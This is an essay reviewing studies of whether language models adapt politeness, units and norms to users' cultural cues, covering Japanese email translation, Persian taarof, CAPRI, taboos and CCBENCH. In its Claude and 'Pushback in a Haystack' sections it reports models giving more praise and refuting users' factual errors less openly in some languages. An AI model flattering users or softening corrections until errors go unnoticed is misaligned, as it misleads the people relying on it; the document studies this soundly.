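Describing the reader changed the use of surnames and intensifiers as much as the full etiquette lesson did, but it did not change the use of job titles or self-deprecation. These are sensible readings of the counts, but the 2.0 for the honorific passive is not, because it comes from dividing a drop of two by a drop of one. The last row has no ratio because the bare and fullest prompts produced the same number of apologies. With counts this small, both faults of the formula appear in real data, each in one of the six features.

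The bottom two rows also show that GPT-4.5 had made some Japanese adjustments before anyone told it about the reader. The bare translations contained apologies of this kind and honorific passives, which the English emails lacked, and they dropped nearly all the pronouns. A ratio that uses the bare translation as its baseline doesn't count these changes. Nasim and colleagues' measure also misses such changes if the neutral prompt is already in the user's language, because the baseline then includes whatever the language itself changes.

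Tenzer and colleagues next recruited 50 native speakers of Japanese online and had each rate all 15 translations. On a seven-point scale for whether the politeness, directness and formality were appropriate, translations from the bare prompt averaged 5.52, those from the prompt describing the reader 5.72, and those from the prompt explaining the etiquette 5.83. Describing the reader accounted for about two thirds of the total gain (0.20 out of 0.31), and the difference between the two fuller prompts was not statistically significant. Ratings of how willing the readers would be to do what the email asked rose from 5.41 to 5.55 to 5.64, and only the difference between the bare and fullest prompts was significant.

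The gains are notably small. Readers rated the bare translations well above the middle of the scale, even though these kept the supervisor's first name. People may be more forgiving of a fictional email in an online survey than a real department head would be. The participants did not see the English versions and had nothing at stake. But a difference that looks large when experts code the text may also matter less to the people who read it. A ratio such as PCS can't settle this, because dividing one shift by another removes the scale. A response with a PCS of 0.2 could be one that readers find rude or one they hardly notice.

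### When politeness means refusing

Persian taarof is a harder test because it often requires a different act, not just softer wording. Taarof is a system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they may not mean and refuse things they may want. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) gives the example of an Iranian taxi driver who says at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." Thanking the driver and getting out would be polite by American standards, but in taarof the passenger is supposed to insist on paying.

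The benchmark has 450 role-play scenarios, each with an expected response drawn from academic and cultural sources. Taarof is the right behaviour in most of them and out of place in the rest, but the two kinds of scenario can look very similar. If a boss in an Iranian office gets up for coffee and offers the employee a cup, the employee should decline at first. If an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, refusing could seem disrespectful. The model plays one of the characters and replies in its own words, and GPT-4 judges whether the reply meets the expectation. In a check of 50 replies, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 94% of the time.

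Five models from 2024 scored only 34% to 42% where taarof was expected. On a sample of the scenarios, eleven native speakers averaged 81.8%, eleven heritage speakers 60.0%, and eleven people with no Iranian background 42.3%, about the same as the best model. The models scored 76% to 93% where taarof was out of place, but a model that accepted every offer and answered every question directly would also do well on those scenarios.

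The standard prompts were in English and set the scene "in Iran". Gohari Sadr and colleagues also tried leaving out the country, and translating the scenarios into Persian. Leaving out Iran made little difference to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. It lowered the small Llama 3 model's score by 11.7 points and that of Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text, by 4.5. Switching to Persian raised every model's score. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points, DeepSeek V3 gained 32.0 (from 36.6% to 68.6%), Claude gained 25.2, and the two small models gained between 11 and 13.

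This is almost the reverse of what Veselovsky and colleagues found with questions about cities and drinks, where stating the country worked well and using the local language hardly worked at all. This may be because the taxi task takes more steps. Knowing that the user lives in Turkey is almost enough to choose Istanbul over Chicago, but someone who knows that a taxi is in Iran still has to remember that offers there may be ritual, recognise this one as an example, and turn it down. Persian may make some of these steps unnecessary, because a model trained on a lot of Persian text has learned set phrases for refusing offers and can produce them without reasoning about Iran. The larger models gained most from the switch to Persian, which would make sense if they had learned more of those phrases.

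However, the Persian scenarios were translations of the ones set in Iran, so none of them left the country out. The gain shows what the language adds when the country is already stated, but not what it does alone.

PCS would be useless here for the larger models, because if "in Iran" counts as the explicit prompt, its effect is close to zero and dividing by it produces noise. The example also raises doubts about what counts as an explicit prompt. The prompt named the country but didn't tell GPT-4o to follow Iranian etiquette, and the model apparently didn't infer that it should. Giving Llama 3 twelve worked examples raised its score on held-out scenarios where taarof was expected from 37.2% to 57.6%. Further training on pairs of good and bad replies raised it to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' level. The same training improved its score where taarof was out of place from 63% to 70%,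 so the model had not just learned to refuse everything.

General measures of politeness did not detect the problem. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% did what Persian etiquette calls for. When a co-worker offered to share lunch, one reply was "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some." The reply is warm, but it should have declined the offer. A study that scored such replies for warmth or formality could record a large cultural shift in a model that still accepted offers it should decline, such as a free taxi ride.

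Scoring replies against a cultural norm is also difficult. Some replies were right for the wrong reason. GPT-4o, for example, insisted on paying for a meal because "it's customary in our culture for the man" to pay, although the researchers say the norm applies regardless of gender and nobody had told the model it was a man. In another scenario, a boss suggests sushi to an employee who is allergic to seafood. The expected behaviour is to avoid direct requests and hold back personal needs at first, so the researchers list a reply that proposes a restaurant without seafood as a failure. Many Iranians might make an exception for an allergy. The native speakers themselves departed from the expected responses 18% of the time, so 100% is not obviously the ideal score, just as 1.0 is not obviously the ideal for PCS.

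Role-play also differs from ordinary use, in which an assistant doesn't have to refuse coffee itself. It is more likely to be asked to explain to a visitor to Tehran what the driver meant, or to write a reply for an Iranian user. A model could do either well and still play the passenger badly.

### Hindi, Urdu and the meaning of no difference

In the taarof study, changing the language also changed the grammar, vocabulary and cultural associations. Hindi and Urdu allow a cleaner comparison because they share most of their grammar and everyday vocabulary. They have different scripts, and people associate Hindi mainly with India and Urdu mainly with Pakistan and with South Asian Muslims. If a model's manner differed between the two, grammar would be an unlikely cause. Nasim and colleagues found no difference between Hindi and Urdu at baseline, which looks like evidence that the models are insensitive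 to a language's cultural associations.

That conclusion requires more than a null result, partly because the estimate may be imprecise. Suppose each of the 60 scenarios gives one Hindi score and one Urdu score, and the differences between them have a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error of the average difference is 1/√60, or about 0.13, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.25 points either way. A measured average difference of zero would be compatible with a real difference of up to a quarter of a point. Testing more models on the same scenarios would help less than it seems, because different models' responses to the same scenario are not independent.

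The features may also be too coarse. A model could open a letter with *namaste* in Hindi and *assalam-o-alaikum* in Urdu, use more Persian vocabulary in the Urdu letter, and still receive the same marks for deference and hedging in both, even though it had picked up the associations very well. Hindi and Urdu speakers may also want much the same degree of deference in the same situations, in which case there would be no difference in these features to find. Both languages have the respectful pronoun *aap*, and a clerk in Lucknow and one in Lahore might both use it to a supervisor.

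*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) put the same questions about demonstratives, the words for "this" and "that", to people and models in Chinese and English. In the condition about distant objects seen from the speaker's own position, 81.5% of English speakers chose one answer, while Chinese speakers split between that answer (52.0%) and another (44.5%). The models' answers differed by at most 6 percentage points between the two languages. Because the people differed by nearly 30 points, the models' small difference shows a failure to adapt. This is a failure of interpretation rather than manner of speaking, but a comparison of Hindi and Urdu would need similar human data before a null result could show that models fail to adapt.

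Even a convincing null result would apply only to the weakest cues. It would show that choosing Urdu over Hindi is not enough to change how a model speaks, but the model might still speak differently if the user mentioned Karachi.

### Why would naming a culture reduce hedging?

The drop in hedging under explicit prompts is odd, since one might expect a model to hedge more when told about a culture that values indirectness. The drop may occur because alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like, suppresses hedging.

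There is good evidence that this training makes models sound too sure of themselves. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traced overconfidence in English to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The people comparing responses were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

But a general suppression of hedging would not produce a negative shift. Call the amount of hedging that training removes *s*, and suppose it is the same for every prompt:

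explicit shift = (explicit hedging − *s*) − (neutral hedging − *s*) = explicit hedging − neutral hedging

If alignment training suppresses hedging by the same amount whether or not the prompt names a culture, the suppression cancels out of the shift. If training had removed nearly all hedging, both scores would be close to zero and so would the shift. Otherwise, training could explain a drop only if it suppressed hedging more when the prompt names a culture, which *Relying on the Unreliable* did not test.

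Other explanations don't need this assumption. A model asked how to turn down a colleague's invitation has reason to say that it depends on the workplace, but not once the user specifies that the workplace is in Seoul. The model might also replace hedges with other ways of softening a message. In Tenzer and colleagues' emails, phrases such as "I believe" and "unfortunately" fell from three in the English originals to one in the bare translations, while honorific passives rose from zero to three. A researcher who counted only the hedges would conclude that the Japanese emails were blunter.

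Alignment-trained models can also hedge more where the language calls for it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty or doubt in Japanese were weak ones, which signal doubt. In Mandarin 80% were strong, compared with 53% in German and 42% in English. These differences broadly match what linguists have documented about speakers of these languages. The researchers first showed the models example answers containing such expressions, so the percentages don't measure how often GPT-4o would hedge in an ordinary conversation. They are still evidence against the idea that training has evened out hedging across languages.

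A direct test would be to run the neutral and explicit prompts on versions of the same model from before and after alignment training. The OLMo models would suit this because their intermediate versions are public. If the drop in hedging appeared only in the later versions, the explanation would have much stronger support.

### Claude in twenty languages

Researchers wrote the prompts for all of these experiments. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* examined a sample of 309,815 real conversations with Claude in the 20 languages people use with it most. All involved subjective tasks, such as deciding whether to take a new job. A Claude model marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each response expressed, and the researchers reduced these marks to four scales. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

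Claude's manner varied most between languages on the scale from warmth to rigour. It was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more polite language and humour and affirmed people's ideas more often. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was also most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

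So Claude's manner varies with the language in ordinary use, even when the prompt doesn't name a culture. PCS leaves out this kind of change when the neutral prompt is already in Hindi.

It is harder to say how much Claude's manner varies. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation left after the controls, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out language bias in the labelling. If the labelling model is more likely to label a Hindi sentence as warm than an equally warm Russian one, some of the measured difference comes from the labelling. The controls also cover only what the labels record. A user can write in a friendly tone without expressing any of the listed values, and Claude may be responding to that tone.

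Anthropic says it doesn't know what causes the variation, so it is also unclear whether the variation is adaptation. Claude might be following the conversational norms of each language, or its training might have produced the intended character more reliably in languages with more data. If rigour is part of that character and Hindi has less data, Claude would be less rigorous in Hindi regardless of what Hindi speakers wanted. Anthropic is also unsure how much of the variation is desirable.

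Other developers' models show a similar pattern when users get their facts wrong. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models. Four of them, from Alibaba's Qwen family and from Google, openly refuted errors less often in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English. Five of the seven gave the most praise in Hindi. When the models did object in those three languages, most of their objections were only indirect. The researchers note that this fits the common generalisation that speakers of these languages tend to communicate more implicitly than speakers of English or German.

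Correcting someone indirectly may be good manners, but it works only if the reader notices the correction, and a reader who has the facts wrong is poorly placed to guess what the reply's praise leaves out. To find out whether the models have adapted or just become less useful, someone would have to ask Hindi speakers whether they still believed the error after reading the reply.

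## Recognising a user's background and acting on it

A model that gives a French user a temperature in Fahrenheit may have missed the signs that the user was French, or recognised them and used Fahrenheit anyway. Both mistakes lower its score equally, but they need different remedies. Training on more French text might fix only the first.

To adapt to a weak cue, a model has to notice the cue, infer the context, recall the convention for that context, and apply it in its answer. Suppose a user called Antoine, whose phone number begins with 06, sends a photo of a thermometer and asks for the temperature.

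| Step | In the example | Evidence of failure at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the cue | The name and the number say something about the user | Asked what the conversation reveals about the user, the model mentions neither |
| Infer the context | Antoine is probably French | The model mentions the name and number but can't say which country they suggest |
| Recall the convention | France uses Celsius | Asked which scale France uses, the model gets it wrong |
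| Apply the convention | "40 °C" | The model passes the other three tests and still answers "104 °F" |

A wrong unit could come from any of these steps. If changing the cue from Antoine to James changes the answer, the model must have processed the name. If the answer stays the same, the failure could be at any step.

The questions in the table can also change what they are meant to measure. A model asked where Antoine is from may work it out only because it was asked. A correct reply shows that the model can infer the country, but not that it had done so before choosing a unit.

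### A thermometer at six levels of cue

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, by Yisong Miao, Jian Zhu and Vered Shwartz, presents CAPRI (Cultural and Pragmatic Response Inference), a dataset built to separate inferring a user's background from acting on it. The dataset focuses mainly on units of measurement, because most countries have one standard unit for each quantity. A model's answers can therefore be compared with a right answer, whereas Pragmatic Context Sensitivity could only compare them with each other.

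CAPRI has 4,992 conversations about 172 images. Each image comes with a casual chat, a request for information and a customer-support call, and each of these has versions for up to ten countries: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 3,672 of the conversations, the user ends by asking for a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price. The questions about distance and room size have no version for the UK because people there mix metric and imperial units.

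In one of the support calls, the user needs help with a thermometer marked in both Fahrenheit and Celsius. The French version has six levels:

1. The user asks for the temperature and says nothing else.
2. The user goes through the whole call first, but neutral wording replaces the name and phone number.
3. The user gives the name Antoine and then asks the question.
4. The user also gives the number 06 12 34 56 78 before asking.
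5. The call runs to its natural end, with both cues, before the question.
6. The neutral call returns, with "I am from France" added at the start.

In the American version, the user is named James and has the phone number (302) 555-0182. The thermometer shows both scales, so 40 °C and 104 °F are both accurate, and the researchers grade only the unit. In a separate test, they give the model the same conversation and ask which country the user is from.

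The study tested Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Without cues, the models hardly ever named the right country, but the best model in each family gave the right unit 30% to 60% of the time. Country accuracy rose to around 80% with one cue and was almost perfect with two. Unit accuracy rose much more slowly. Stating the country narrowed the difference for every family except Llama.

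Llama therefore seems to have trouble recalling or applying the convention, since it didn't need to infer the country. The other models mostly gave the right unit once told the country, so they could recall and apply the conventions, but they failed to get from "Antoine" to "Celsius" in one step.

### Averaging over possible backgrounds

A name is only weak evidence of where someone lives, so a good answer should allow for several possibilities. Miao and colleagues express this with a formula, in which X is the conversation, B a possible background and y an answer:

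P(y | X) = Σ P(y | X, B) × P(B | X), summed over all B

Suppose that after reading "Antoine" a model gives France a probability of 0.7, the United States 0.2 and Brazil 0.1. It would use Celsius with a probability of 0.95 for a French or Brazilian user and 0.05 for an American one. Then:

P(Celsius) = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.77

The researchers set the models to give their most probable answer, so this model would always use Celsius. Mistaking Antoine for a Brazilian would do no harm, because Brazil and his own country both use Celsius. A model that followed the formula and knew the conventions should therefore get the unit right at least as often as the country. The models got the unit right less often, which suggests that they weren't using what they could infer.

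The models' defaults also fit the formula badly. When asked for the user's country without any cues, they most often declined to name one, but the country they named most was the United States. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model named it 94% of the time. If that guess had determined its units, and it otherwise behaved as in the example above, it would have used Celsius only about 10% of the time. But the models mostly defaulted to metric units, which suggests that the two defaults come from different sources.

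Price was the exception, with Gemini choosing dollars every time. Word frequency on the web only partly explains this. "USD" appears about twice as often as the other currencies in the test combined, but imperial units also account for about 70% of mentions of speed units.

The metric default makes raw unit scores hard to interpret. A program that ignored the user and always answered in metric units and US dollars would be right in about 74% of the conversations, according to CAPRI's answer key. That is better than any of the models did without cues, so they must have often given other units or no usable unit. A model could also score 74% without adapting to the user. Results for American users and for prices are more informative than the average.

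### When an answer changes for the wrong reason

The other 1,320 conversations contain questions with no single right answer, such as whether a clock shows afternoon or evening, or whether a basket holds "some" or "half" of its eggs. Miao and colleagues found that a model's answers differed between countries more often as cues accumulated.

But Gemini's answers to ten clock images show why a change alone is poor evidence of adaptation. Adding one cue changed "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. Gemini reacted to the cue, or perhaps just to a longer conversation, but in much the same way whatever the country.

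The evidence that a model's defaults sometimes match its developer's country is also weak. Chinese cues changed the Qwen model's answers 4.5% of the time and American cues 6.8%, each with a margin of error of about 4.3 points. Indian and Iranian cues tied with Chinese cues for the fewest changes.

### How well do people do?

To check that the cues were strong enough, the researchers asked people who had lived in each country for at least five of the past 15 years to play the chatbot. The participants saw the full conversations with both cues and used the expected unit in 91% of 737 conversations written for their own country, and in 75% of 124 American ones mixed in as a control.

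The 75% is the better measure of whether people can act on cues, because someone from France who ignores the conversation and answers in Celsius out of habit will still be right about every French user. Only the American conversations would reveal the habit, and participants from Israel got one of ten of those right. The researchers also excluded participants whose answers were mostly wrong or who had used only the units of the country where they now live, so the 91% is partly a result of these exclusions.

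Some Japanese and Korean participants gave room sizes in *jō* and *pyeong*, traditional units that the answer key doesn't include. So even the choice of unit can have more than one right answer, which the design doesn't allow for.

### How implicit is the task?

CAPRI's conversations imply the user's country, but the prompt tells the model that its answer "should be customized to the user's preference and cultural background". The model therefore has to work out which background is relevant, but doesn't have to recognise for itself that background matters. An ordinary user who asks what a thermometer reads doesn't give the model such an instruction.

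The gap is more striking because the models had been told to adapt and often didn't. Because of that instruction, CAPRI provides little evidence of how often a model would adapt without being told to. The same models would probably do worse without the instruction, but the study didn't test this.

The prompt also requires a single value and unit, even when the model is unsure. In ordinary use, a model could reply "40 °C (104 °F)", which would suit both Antoine and James. The researchers made the answers easy to score by ruling this out, but they also forced the model to make a choice that an assistant can often avoid.

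A small follow-up translated 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese, which made the country obvious to the larger Qwen model even without other cues. The model still gave the price in US dollars 29% of the time when the conversation contained only the question, and 5% of the time with both cues. The gap was much smaller than in English.

### A lasting limit or a matter of settings?

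The results so far come from models that answered immediately. Miao and colleagues also tested the models when they wrote out their reasoning first. With ordinary reasoning, the model reasoned without further guidance, and its unit accuracy improved. With instructed reasoning, the prompt also told the model to infer the user's background before answering. Unit accuracy then matched or exceeded country accuracy, as it should according to the formula.

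The researchers searched the models' reasoning for signs that a model had mentioned a cue, linked it to a country, and used that country to choose the unit. For one of the smaller Gemma models, the search found all three steps in 16% of its ordinary reasoning and 37% of its instructed reasoning. These figures are probably too low, because the search looked for connecting words such as "so" and "since". The researchers also read ten of the larger Qwen model's texts in which the search had found the link to a country but not the use of it, and nine of them did use the country to choose the unit.

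Larger models also did better. With instructions, the share of complete chains rose from 3% in the smallest Gemma model to 93% in the largest, and from 71% in the smaller Qwen model to 97% in the larger. The paper concludes that language models have an intrinsic limitation that guidance can't overcome, but its results support this only for the small models, since the gap almost closed in the large ones.

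Research on combining facts helps explain why reasoning makes such a difference. To get from Antoine to Celsius, a model must recall that Antoine is a French name and that France uses Celsius. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that also combine two facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, with reasoning switched off. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered only 37% to 64% of these from memory, although they knew each fact separately. They answered all of them when the prompt supplied the facts. If CAPRI works the same way, stating the country helps because it leaves the model only one fact to recall.

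Training may determine which facts a model can combine. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found in a controlled experiment that models could recall single facts about people 97% of the time and still fail to combine them. Training on text that combined such facts helped with new questions about the same people, but not with questions about people who hadn't appeared in text like this. If the same is true of countries, a model could recall a country's conventions but fail to connect them to a local name because the two seldom appeared together in its training text.

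Newer models are better at this, though. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, found that GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-fact questions without written reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60%. The comparison is a little uncertain because Gemini 3 Pro has no official way to turn reasoning off and Greenblatt used a workaround. Claude Opus 4 also did better than the later Opus 4.5, so progress wasn't steady. But models have improved so much that their earlier weakness is unlikely to reflect a fixed limit.

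The settings may matter more to users than the limit. Google's documentation lists "minimal" thinking as the default for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the setting CAPRI used for immediate answers. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* introduced a Think button that free users could press for harder questions, but few would press it for a question as simple as a thermometer reading.

Turning reasoning on may not be enough, because the model also has to think about culture. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, using taboos from 77 countries and territories. One taboo is giving a Chinese man a green hat, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. Some prompts asked directly whether such a gift was acceptable. Others were ordinary-looking requests that did not mention the taboo but would lead to breaking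 it, such as (to invent an example) a request for help wrapping a green hat for a father-in-law in Beijing.

Without instructions to consider the user's background, Qwen3-14B gave an offensive or inappropriate answer to 72.5% of these disguised English questions without reasoning and 67.0% with it, an improvement of only 5.5 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, did worse, at 87.0%.

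Some of these failures are due to ignorance, and we can estimate how many from the direct questions. These had yes-or-no answers, so a model that knows a share k of the taboos and guesses at the rest would score k + (1 − k)/2. With reasoning, Qwen3-14B scored 76.3%, which implies that it knew about 53% of the taboos. If it had applied everything it knew, it would have failed on at most 47% of the disguised questions instead of 67%. The estimate is rough because models don't guess evenly, but it leaves a sizeable gap between knowledge and behaviour.

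### Idioms and building blocks

Units and taboos might be special cases. Attia, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Understanding*, tested for a similar gap in how 22 models handle Egyptian Arabic idioms. In the understanding task, the model was given an idiom and chose between two explanations of it. In the use task, it was given a sentence and chose which of two idioms belonged there. On the same 150 idioms, the models averaged 78.5% for understanding and 64.5% for use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest use score, scored 95.3% for understanding and 85.3% for use.

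Both tasks offered two options, so guessing can't explain the difference, but the quality of the wrong options might. GPT-4.1 wrote the wrong explanations from the correct ones, without seeing the idiom, while a native speaker picked each wrong idiom by hand to be plausible. If the wrong idioms were more convincing than the wrong explanations, the use task would be harder for that reason alone.

The use task also stops short of real use, since the model only has to recognise a suitable idiom, not think of one. Still, Attia and colleagues found that model size was more closely related to scores for use than for understanding (R² of 0.60 against 0.27), which resembles the effect of size in CAPRI. Seeing the idiom in a sentence raised understanding to 89.2%. The models could often work out an idiom's meaning from its context, but they were less good at choosing an idiom to suit a context.

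*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable mismatch in a task unrelated to culture. In its game, Build What I Mean, a model follows instructions to build structures out of coloured blocks. Some instructions leave out a colour or a number, and the natural assumption is that the missing detail is the same as in the previous structure. That assumption is always right for one speaker, Pia, but for another, Lisa, it is right for only four of the 12 incomplete instructions. After each turn the model receives feedback on what the speaker meant, so it can learn the difference between the two speakers.

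In one version, models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1 was 0.6 points less confident with Lisa than with Pia, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.28 points less confident. Claude Opus 4.5 differed by only 0.1. In another version, models could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. If p is the chance that the natural assumption is right:

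expected score without asking = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

expected score after asking = 10 − 5 = 5

Asking is worthwhile when p is below 0.75. A builder who knew both speakers would never question Pia and always question Lisa, earning 180 points over the 24 incomplete instructions. Always asking would earn 120 points and never asking would earn 80, assuming no building errors.

None of the models followed the best strategy. GPT-5.1 almost never asked questions, Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction from either speaker, and Claude asked Pia 8.5 questions on average and Lisa 9.5. Bila and colleagues describe this as a dissociation between judgement and action. That description fits Claude poorly, because its confidence had hardly differed between the two speakers.

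The other two models did act on what they had learned about Lisa, but they relied less on her omissions and guessed more, rather than asking questions. In the confidence version, GPT-5.1 made the natural assumption 98% of the time with Pia and 79% with Lisa, and Gemini's rate fell from 89% to 70%. The evidence on questions is also thin, since the study used four orderings of the speakers and items, and the averages are all multiples of a quarter, as four sessions per model would produce.

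### What happens inside the model

All these studies infer what a model knows from its answers. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) also examined the activations of three open models. They wrote 9,261 scenarios based on social norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do with it. The expected answer is to put it aside and open it later.

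The models did better when they chose between two options than when they wrote their own advice. With the country stated, they chose the expected behaviour 76% to 87% of the time and recommended it 58% to 75% of the time. The paper presents this as evidence that recognising a norm is easier than acting on it, but guessing could account for most of the difference. The correction for guessing used above for taboos lowers Qwen's 87.3% to 74.6%, almost the same as its 74.5% for written advice. Gemma's corrected score is about four points above its score for advice, and Llama's is seven points below.

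The activations give clearer evidence about defaults. The researchers recorded each model's activations just before it answered, with and without the country in the prompt. In all three models, naming the United States changed the activations less than naming any other country did. The more a country's name changed them, the more it tended to improve the advice. The models seem to start from something close to an American context, which naming the country partly corrects.

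The main experiment added a false statement to the prompt, such as the claim that Indonesians open gifts immediately. The share of advice that matched the real norm fell to about 18% in Llama and 16% in Gemma, and to 43% in Qwen. The researchers then tested whether the real norm was still available to the models. In Llama and Gemma, where the method was possible, they blocked later parts of the text from drawing on the words of the false statement. Among the scenarios that each model had answered correctly when given only the country, correct advice rose from 26% to 89% in Llama and from 18% to 86% in Gemma.

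This result is not very surprising, because blocking a sentence throughout the model is almost the same as deleting it from the prompt, and a false sentence would not be expected to erase what a model learned in training. The more useful result is that blocking the sentence in only four of Llama's 32 layers restored correct advice in 66% of those scenarios. The statement takes effect about halfway through the model, whether it is true or false.

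Arif and colleagues conclude that the models' errors come from how they weigh information rather than from a lack of knowledge. Their training experiment supports this. Teaching the models more about each country's norms improved their advice but made them even more likely to accept false statements. Adding examples that corrected a false statement raised the share of correct advice when the models were given false statements to between 85% and 93%, including for countries left out of the training. However, the models then followed true statements 5 to 7 percentage points less often than before any training.

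Antoine's case is different, because nothing in his conversation contradicts the fact that France uses Celsius. The experiment shows that a model can encode a convention without using it, but not that the same mechanism operates in CAPRI. Researchers could test this with the same methods. If they could read "France" from a model's activations just before it wrote "104 °F", the model would have inferred the country but not used it. If they couldn't, the model may not have made the inference until someone asked.

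## When an assistant should adapt to a weak cue

The main objection to the argument's third premise, that evaluators can tell better responses to some weak cues from worse ones, is that a greeting, a name or a dialect is poor evidence of what an individual wants. Under CAPRI's answer key, for example, Antoine should get his temperature in Celsius, but someone called Antoine may have moved to Ohio as a child and think in Fahrenheit. An assistant that doesn't adapt to such a cue may therefore be right, and a test that marks it down would reward guessing about people from their names.

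How much force the objection has depends on what the cue is evidence of.

### Location, membership and preference

Some cues bear on where users are, some on which groups they belong to, and some on what they personally want. Suppose a tourist writes in German from a hotel in Osaka and asks which number to call for an ambulance. The answer is 119, even though the language suggests 112, because emergency numbers depend on where the caller is. If the same tourist wants help with an email to a manager in Hamburg, German conventions apply and the hotel is irrelevant. Location cues are therefore useful for questions about laws and phone numbers but almost worthless for questions about manners.

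Group membership is harder to use, even when the assistant identifies it correctly. Suppose Grace Tanaka, who grew up in Ohio with Japanese parents and works at the American branch of a Japanese firm, wants to ask her supervisor, Mr Satō, for two more days on a report. She belongs to both groups, so her background doesn't settle how humble the email should be. That depends on Mr Satō and the habits of the office. Her first name may also affect how a model treats her. *Name of Thrones*, a study of how models rank students, found that a Western first name raised the status the models gave to East and Southeast Asian students, particularly girls.

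A user's preferences can differ from their culture's norms even when the assistant is certain which culture they belong to. An Afghan woman may keep halal, fast during Ramadan, and want to decide about her own operation without consulting her husband. An assistant that knew only that she kept halal and fasted could easily assume, wrongly, that she wanted to consult him. To find out how models treat people like her, researchers need test users who follow some of their culture's norms and reject others.

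### Patients who follow some norms and reject others

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind built around health advice. It has 60 invented users, ten from each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. The cultural norms come from the health profiles of Mosaica, a reference source that culture experts compiled with the communities concerned. Each norm rests on one or more values. Keeping halal, for example, rests on religious adherence, while deferring to a male relative on medical decisions rests on both religious adherence and family duty.

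Each persona either holds a value (+1) or doesn't (−1), at random. The persona's attitude to a norm is then an average:

norm score = mean of the persona's scores on the values behind the norm

A positive score means the persona follows the norm, and a negative score means the persona rejects it. A score of zero is neutral, and the benchmark excludes that norm for that persona.

This produces varied people, but it can't produce the woman who keeps halal and wants to decide for herself. A persona rejects deference to male relatives only if it scores −1 on both family duty and religious adherence, and −1 on religious adherence also makes it reject halal food. A devout persona without a sense of family duty is neutral on deference. The benchmark therefore never tests whether a model would wrongly refer her to her husband.

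GPT-5.2 played each persona in 18 conversations with an assistant, three about health or daily life and 15 on topics from real chat logs. The researchers removed statements such as "I am from" a given country, but kept greetings such as *namaste* and remarks about halal food. They then put 52 questions from online health forums to five models under four conditions. GPT-5.2 also wrote a recommendation for each norm that a persona followed or rejected, and judged whether each answer met it. The follow rate is the share of recommendations met for norms that the persona follows, and the avoid rate is the share met for norms that the persona rejects. These are GPT-5.2's own results as a test subject:

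| What the model receives | Follow rate | Avoid rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| The conversation history, then the question | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| The same, with an instruction to look for cultural cues step by step | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| The persona's norms stated outright, then the question | 22.2% | 50.9% |

Varadarajan and colleagues combine the two rates with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either rate is low:

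combined score = 2 × follow × avoid / (follow + avoid)

With the conversation history, the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.065 × 0.517 / 0.582, or about 0.115. An ordinary average would have been 0.291 and hidden that the model hardly ever accommodated a norm the user followed.

GPT-5.2's avoid rate was already 47.3% in the first row, where the model had no information about the user, because an answer that never mentions halal food suits someone who doesn't keep halal. Adding the history raised the rate by only 4.4 points. Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out a non-Western norm can pass for competence, yet they also describe the avoid rate as a measure of resistance to stereotypes. The change from the first row would be a better measure.

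The same imbalance explains another of their findings. Models adapted less well to personas who followed more of their culture's norms, and the paper suggests that models treat such people as outliers. But suppose GPT-5.2 treats everyone alike, and let *f* be the share of a persona's scored norms that the persona follows. Its expected score with the history is then:

0.065*f* + 0.517(1 − *f*)

This falls from 52% to 6.5% as *f* rises from 0 to 1, so the decline needs no further explanation.

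Weak cues are only part of the problem. Even when the prompt stated the persona's norms, GPT-5.2's combined score was 0.309, and it missed 78% of the recommendations for norms that the persona followed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better, at 0.318, but its avoid rate fell from 45.3% with the history to 39.4% with the norms stated. Telling a model that a patient rejects a practice may make it more likely to mention the practice.

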